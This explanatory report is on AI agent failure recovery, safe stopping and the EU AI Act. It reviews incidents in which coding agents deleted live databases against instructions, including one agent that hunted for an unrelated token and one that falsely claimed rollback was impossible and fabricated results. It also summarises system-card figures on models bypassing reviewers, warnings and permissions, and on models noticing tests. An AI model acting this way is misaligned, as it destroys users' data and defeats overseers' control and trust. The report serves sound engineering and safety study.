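| The bank declines the card | 20 | 20 | 0 |
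| The ticketing system fails after the cancellation | 10 | 10 | 10, with a seat still on hold |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 10 |

Reserving first doesn't prevent the 50 sold seats and declined cards, but the agent discovers them while the customer still has the morning ticket. The remaining ten customers are also better off, because nobody else can buy their seats while the airline holds them. Before cancelling anything, the agent should check that the hold lasts long enough for a retry or for staff to step in.

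The same order works for many other tasks. The agent first takes the steps it can undo, starting with those most likely to fail. It then takes the step it can't undo, and the steps after that should be ones that will succeed if it keeps trying. An airline could remove the remaining gap by offering an exchange tool that cancels the old ticket and issues the new one in a single transaction, so the agent could never stop between the two.

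### Holding back calls until the task succeeds

A saga lets each step take effect and repairs it later if necessary, which doesn't work for a sent email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles each tool call according to whether its effects can be reversed.

| Type of change | While the agent works | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
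| Reversible, such as a hotel booking | The call runs at once | The booking stands | Atomix cancels the booking |
| Easy to delay, such as writing a local file | Atomix keeps the change aside | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email or a bank transfer | Atomix holds the call | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

In the Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then writes a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and never sends the email. When several agents work on the same booking, Atomix holds each agent's changes until earlier work on that booking has finished.

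Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or stray changes. It completed 53%, or one task fewer, with a method that restores a checkpoint and repeats the calls. With six other methods, including sagas, it completed between 0% and 7%.

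In 500 trials of an email test, something went wrong that should have stopped an email. Atomix sent none of these emails, the checkpoint method sent 200 and sagas sent 400. All three delivered the 500 emails they should have sent. Two other methods also held back every invalid email, but programmers had to write more code for each tool.

Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Because Atomix holds calls back, the agent gets a response that the email is in a queue, so it shouldn't tell the customer to check their inbox. The agent also can't wait for a reply to an email that hasn't gone out, so a task that needs a reply has to be split into two transactions.

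If a task ends with two irreversible calls, the second can fail after the first has gone through. For example, an agent might email a customer to confirm a bank transfer that then fails. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no system above the tools can prevent this, because the email and payment services would have to coordinate with each other. Atomix retries the second call a limited number of times, then stops and records which call went through and which failed.

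*Cordon* (2026) describes a similar design that also checks whether the agent still has authority for its actions before releasing them. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. It saves each operation's inputs, outputs and context, so the system can reverse the operation even if the agent that performed it is no longer available. It also records which operations depend on others and uses this to order the compensating actions.

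Someone still has to choose the compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for asking a language model to find one for each tool, since the model may get it wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require any company rule that allows an agent to change something to also specify how to compensate for the change. For the flight task, the airline's developers would pair "hold a seat" with "release the hold" before the agent ran.

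Few agent systems have any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### What recovery can't undo

A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox. A correction may limit the harm, but a customer who has read the wrong flight time may already have arranged a lift to the airport. Disclosed data is harder to deal with because a correction doesn't help. If an agent sends a passport number to the wrong company, deleting the agent's copy doesn't remove the company's. A harness therefore has to stop disclosures before they happen.

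Restoring an old record can also erase changes that other people have made since. Suppose an agent enters the wrong phone number for a customer at 2 p.m., and the customer updates their address at 3 p.m. If the harness restores the whole record from 1 p.m., it removes both the wrong number and the new address. A compensating action can change only the phone number. It should first check that the record still contains the number the agent entered, since the customer may have already corrected it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's changes may require coordination with the others.

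Compensating actions can fail too. If each one works 98% of the time and a task needs five, all five will succeed only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The system should make these actions safe to repeat, record which ones have succeeded and retry the rest. If one keeps failing, a person has to take over. Some compensating actions cost money even when they succeed, such as when a hotel charges a cancellation fee.

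The agent may also have lost the authority to compensate. If an airline withdraws an agent's access to the booking system for breaking a rule, the agent can no longer release the seats it put on hold. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tested whether a system could roll back an agent's changes after the agent's authority had lapsed. The airline could keep a separate account for compensating actions, controlled by fixed code or staff.

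### What counts as a safe state

If an agent can neither go back nor finish, it has to leave the work in a safe state. For an agent, this means that three conditions hold:

- no call is still in progress, and no call with an unknown outcome could do further harm;
- nobody's position gets worse while the work waits;
- a person knows that the work is waiting and has the information to continue it.

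The second condition usually has a time limit. Suppose the agent has cancelled the morning ticket and the airline is holding an evening seat until 6 p.m. The customer loses nothing if staff respond in an hour, but may lose the seat if staff respond the next day. The harness should save this deadline with the task and alert staff early enough for them to act.

The third condition is easy to overlook. A customer may still have a valid morning ticket, but if nobody tells them that the change to an evening flight failed, they may miss the morning flight.

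### An orderly stop

Ending the agent's process doesn't ensure any of these conditions. The payment service may still carry out a request that the agent has already sent, and other agents may continue with work it gave them. An orderly stop has seven steps:

1. The harness starts no new work. It refuses any call that would change something, unless the stop itself requires it.
2. It stops any sub-agents, which are other agents working on parts of the task, and confirms that each one has stopped. Otherwise a sub-agent might buy a ticket after the main agent has given up.
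3. It settles the calls in progress by waiting for replies and checking the status of any call that doesn't get one. It records a call it can't settle as unknown, because recording it as failed might lead someone to repeat it.
4. It moves the task to the nearest safe state, for instance by releasing an unneeded reservation or completing a purchase that the customer has approved. If the agent has been breaking rules, fixed code or a member of staff should do this instead of the model.
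5. It releases locks, which prevent others from changing a record while the agent works on it. It keeps any hold that protects the customer, such as the one on the evening seat.
6. It saves the conversation, the record of calls and the idempotency keys, so that whoever takes over can continue without repeating anything.
7. It reports what the agent has done and what it hasn't.

The harness should release its lock on a booking only when no purchase is in progress. Otherwise, a staff member could open the booking, see no ticket and buy a second one.

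Suppose the airline has to stop its agent just after the $40 payment times out. A useful handover report could look like this.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Done | The agent cancelled the morning ticket at 2:02 p.m., and the customer has $200 in credit. |
| Not done | The customer has no evening ticket and has received no email. |
| Unknown | The $40 payment timed out at 2:03 p.m. and may still go through. |
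| Deadline | The airline is holding an evening seat until 6 p.m. |
| Next step | Use the saved key to settle the payment, then issue the ticket. |

The harness should rely on its own records of completed calls, because agents sometimes tell users they held back from an action they have already taken. Atomix keeps a similar record of abandoned transactions. It marks each change as "clean" if the compensating action worked, "leaked" if an irreversible action took effect, and "unresolved" if something still needs attention.

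### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, so each provider has to work out what the term means for its own system.

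Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows providers to achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so such plans are one option among several.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a later package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

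An agent that screens job applicants would fall within the high-risk categories, while one that only changes airline tickets normally would not. The screening agent's provider would have to consider what happens if someone presses the stop button partway through a batch. If the agent has already rejected 40 of 100 applicants and emailed 20 of them, stopping it would leave 20 people rejected without knowing it and 60 waiting for a decision. To halt in a safe state, the system would at least have to hold the unsent emails and give a recruiter a list of the applicants in each group.

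## What do real incidents show about pushing on and about stopping?

In real incidents, coding agents have deleted live databases by carrying on when they should have stopped to ask, and driverless cars have blocked streets by stopping to wait for help. In several of the deletions, the harmful command ran without error. Recovering the data depended mainly on whether a copy survived somewhere the command didn't reach.

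### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building apps. He had spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing.

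The agent deleted the live database anyway, losing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). SFist (2025) reports that the agent later wrote that it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show every proposed change first. That explanation isn't reliable evidence of what triggered the deletion, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true.

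The agent's reports after the deletion were also wrong. The *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists fabricated test results, fake data and a false claim that rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, tried the rollback and got the data back, but the reposted press article credits Replit with the recovery.

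The deletion could be undone, but the agent told its user that it couldn't. The missing safeguard was a block on changes during the freeze. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, since the agent could still run the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and said the company would separate development databases from live ones and improve rollback.

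### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, asked Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. Slashdot quotes the agent's later explanation that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". The agent carried on as if the folder existed.

On Windows, a command to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the missing folder's name. According to Anuraag Gupta's analysis, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent gave every file the same new name. Every move would appear to succeed, but each would overwrite the file moved before it, leaving only the last one.

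When Anuraag Gupta couldn't find the folder, he asked the agent to reverse what it had done. It looked for the files in a folder that had never existed, then told him that it had lost his data. The agent couldn't undo the moves because it had made no copies, and nobody restored the files. It could have prevented the loss with a read-only check, either confirming that the folder existed before moving anything or moving one file and then looking for it in the new place.

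This account comes from one user, but he published what the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes as a purported full log of the session, which is more than most such reports include.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder tells the story in detail in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April, an agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It then took four steps:

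1. It found that a login credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It searched for a token that would authorise the deletion, and found one in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete request, which went through without any confirmation.

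The volume held the live database, which was gone nine seconds later, apparently along with its backups. The agent afterwards wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in an article on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway later recovered the full database. The two accounts disagree about how well Railway had protected the data.

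| Point | Crane (customer, before the recovery) | Abdelwahab (Railway, after it) |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they went with it | Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site; the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Tokens | Every token gives full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear |
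| Recovery | Railway couldn't say after 30 hours whether it was possible | Railway recovered all the data |

They agree that the main weakness was the lack of an undo period on the route an agent was most likely to use. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly deleted the volume at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

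The agent could also have safely asked for the right credential at the first step. It had an instruction against destructive commands, but the part it quoted afterwards concerned git, a program that tracks versions of code. The deletion was a request to a hosting company, not a git command, so a check that matched the rule's exact words would have allowed it. Crane argues that such instructions are only advice and that the hosting service has to enforce the limits.

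### Live databases mistaken for test copies

The PocketOS agent deleted live data because it thought it was working on a test system. Agents made similar mistakes in two incidents in July 2026, without having to search for a token.

In the first incident, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for testing on a local machine. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran the project's tests and then cleaned up by emptying a table of users and the tables linked to it. The project's settings used the live database's address for the test database. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

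In the second incident, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a live database so that it could repair the structure of a personal project, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database that it can wipe and rebuild. The agent supplied the live database's address instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

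Madden (2026) blames tools more than agents in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog. Madden explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without confirmation. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to enter an address by hand. When a tool refuses a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the refusal, such as "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." An agent trying to finish its task may follow that advice. So when tools explain their refusals, as GitHub Next recommends, the explanation should point to a safe next step.

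Prisma's newest version has no reset command and no shadow database. It also refuses to change a database that isn't in the state the change was written for, which would catch many attempts to change the wrong database. Madden is promoting this version, but admits that no tool can stop an agent that has the database's password from connecting directly. Giving the agent a password that works only on the test copy is a stronger protection.

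An agent can also delete important data while cleaning up its own mistake. In March 2026, a Claude Code agent working for Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course provider DataTalks.Club, accidentally created duplicates. It deleted the live database while trying to remove them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. AWS, which hosted the data, restored it within 24 hours.

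Each of these three deletions began with an ordinary command that the database accepted, so a retry limit or a better error classifier would not have prevented them. The harness needed to check which database the command would affect. Reddy and colleagues' gates compare a proposed call with the current records, and a similar gate could check whether a database is live before running any command that deletes data.

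### Waymo cars in a power cut, December 2025

Like language-model agents, Waymo's driverless taxis act without a person's approval and call for help when unsure. On 20 December 2025, a substation failure cut power across much of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of one power outage. The outage led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

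*WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that cars stalled in junctions and blocked main roads, and that at least one city official said they had impeded emergency vehicles. Some of the cars blocked one another. A comment published by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that staff may not be able to clear such a jam if they treat each car as a separate case, because certain cars have to be moved first.

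An invented example shows how quickly the need for staff can grow. Suppose a company has 500 cars, each car needs help once every four hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The company receives 125 requests an hour, which keeps about two people busy. If a power cut makes every car need help once every ten minutes, the company receives 3,000 requests an hour and needs 50 people.

A company that staffs for the average number of requests will therefore have too few people when one event affects every car. The same could happen to an airline if its AI agents all refer customers to staff when the booking system fails. Each agent would be right to ask for help, given what it knows, but together they would create a queue that leaves customers stranded.

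Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

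Two recovery measures were missing or came too late. A car waiting for an answer needed a safe place to wait, and a junction isn't one. The company also needed to stop accepting new trips once unanswered requests reached a set limit, before the queue grew out of control.

### The Cruise crash, October 2023

A driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, did serious harm when it tried to move to a safer place after a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the taxi, which ran her over and stopped. The taxi's software then classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman still underneath. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her, according to Fortune (2024).

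A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the road for other traffic. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found three errors that led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

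After colliding with a person, the car should have stayed where it first stopped until someone had checked around and underneath it. A stationary car in a traffic lane is also a hazard, but a smaller one than a moving car with someone beneath it. Software agents need the same caution with automatic clean-up. A harness may do new damage if it runs a rollback or a compensating action when the state left by a failed task is unknown, and the DataTalks.Club deletion began as a clean-up.

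Cruise's reporting of the crash was a second failure. The company gave regulators and officials a video, or tried to play it for them, but did not tell them in words that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise announced that the law firm Quinn Emanuel had interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. However, Cruise had hired the firm, and Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that General Motors was also its client. Cruise suspended its service after the crash and paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to the AI Incident Database.

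### How often do models work around obstacles?

AI companies measure some of this behaviour before they release a model and publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of runs or tasks in which each model behaved badly.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
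|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has just blocked a command | Retrying a similar command or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The system has refused access or shown a warning | Getting the task done another way, against the warning's intent | 64% | 19% |
| Office tasks with unclear instructions | Any of several unintended outcomes, such as a payment or data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same kind of tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | The same outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
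| Replays of real coding tasks | Behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first two tests start just after the model meets an obstacle, so they measure what it does next, not how often it meets one. OpenAI ran them without the outer safeguards that its products use. Both models ignored the warnings much more often than they ignored the reviewer, perhaps partly because most of the warnings protected nothing important. The reviewer's message also told the model not to try anything similar.

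The office tasks took place in realistic email, messaging and sales programs. OpenAI deliberately made them difficult, with similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. Without the rules on asking, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of the runs that tested for them and Astra in 6.8%. With the rules, the rates fell to 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs without the rules, and neither model took one with the rules.

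For the replays, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both models write a new ending, while another model simulated the tools' replies. A monitor then rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 ratings of 3 or higher and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to add fake users to a test system. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it used an administrator's connection to write the users directly into the database.

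Astra's 19% and 0.063% are compatible. The 19% includes even trivial workarounds in situations that OpenAI designed to provoke them, while the 0.063% covers only serious misbehaviour in ordinary work. The 19% is therefore more useful to a company that wants to know how an agent will act after a refusal, and the 0.063% is more useful for estimating how many serious cases to expect.

The replays may understate the problem because the models sometimes suspected a test. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol.

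The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra under more pressure, using simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by mistake. Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked the user for permission first (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic replies (27%). A harness that pauses for approval therefore has to block the action until a person answers.

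Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two tests for destructive actions, one that uses simulated company systems and one that reruns parts of real Claude Code sessions. In the first, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident. These figures come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on the card.

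In the second test, the models took over sessions that Anthropic had chosen because they contained a destructive action, and another model judged what they did next. In one place, hugobowne's *Claude Code* reports that Opus 4.6 acted destructively about 40% of the time and Mythos Preview about 15%. In another, it gives ranges of 40–48% and 18–25%. Either way, Opus 4.6 did much worse than its 8.2% in the first test.

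The behaviour persists in newer models. A reader in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quotes Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, which says the model still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals".

### Limits of incident reports

Incident reports can show how a failure happened, but not how often such failures happen. Nobody publishes how many times agents have worked on live databases, so ten reported deletions could mean a rate of one in 100,000 if agents had done a million such tasks, or one in 100 million if they had done a billion.

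Successful recoveries rarely become news. If the PocketOS agent had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked for help, Crane would have had no incident to write about. Near misses, such as commands that a permission check blocked, go unreported for the same reason. Most unnecessary stops also go unreported, because a coding agent that gives up too early leaves only an unfinished task. Stalled taxis are an exception because people on the street can see them. The number of published cases therefore doesn't show that agents push on too far more often than they stop unnecessarily. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is a rare count of successes, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many cars waited too long.

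Many of the accounts also come from people with something to gain or lose. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway and Prisma used their accounts to promote safer products. The report on Claude Opus 5 began with one anonymous user on Reddit. In several cases, the most quoted evidence is the agent's own apology, which may be no more reliable than what Replit's agent said about rollback.

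Incident records can retain early claims that later reports correct. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry compiled by software from news reports, lists "significant data loss". Tom's Hardware and Railway both later reported that PocketOS got its data back. A count of permanent losses based on the OECD entry alone would therefore wrongly include this incident.

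Companies that hold complete logs can search them for unreported incidents, but can still miss some. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. The search missed a set of records. Staff reviewed those in August 2026 and found a fourth case, from January.
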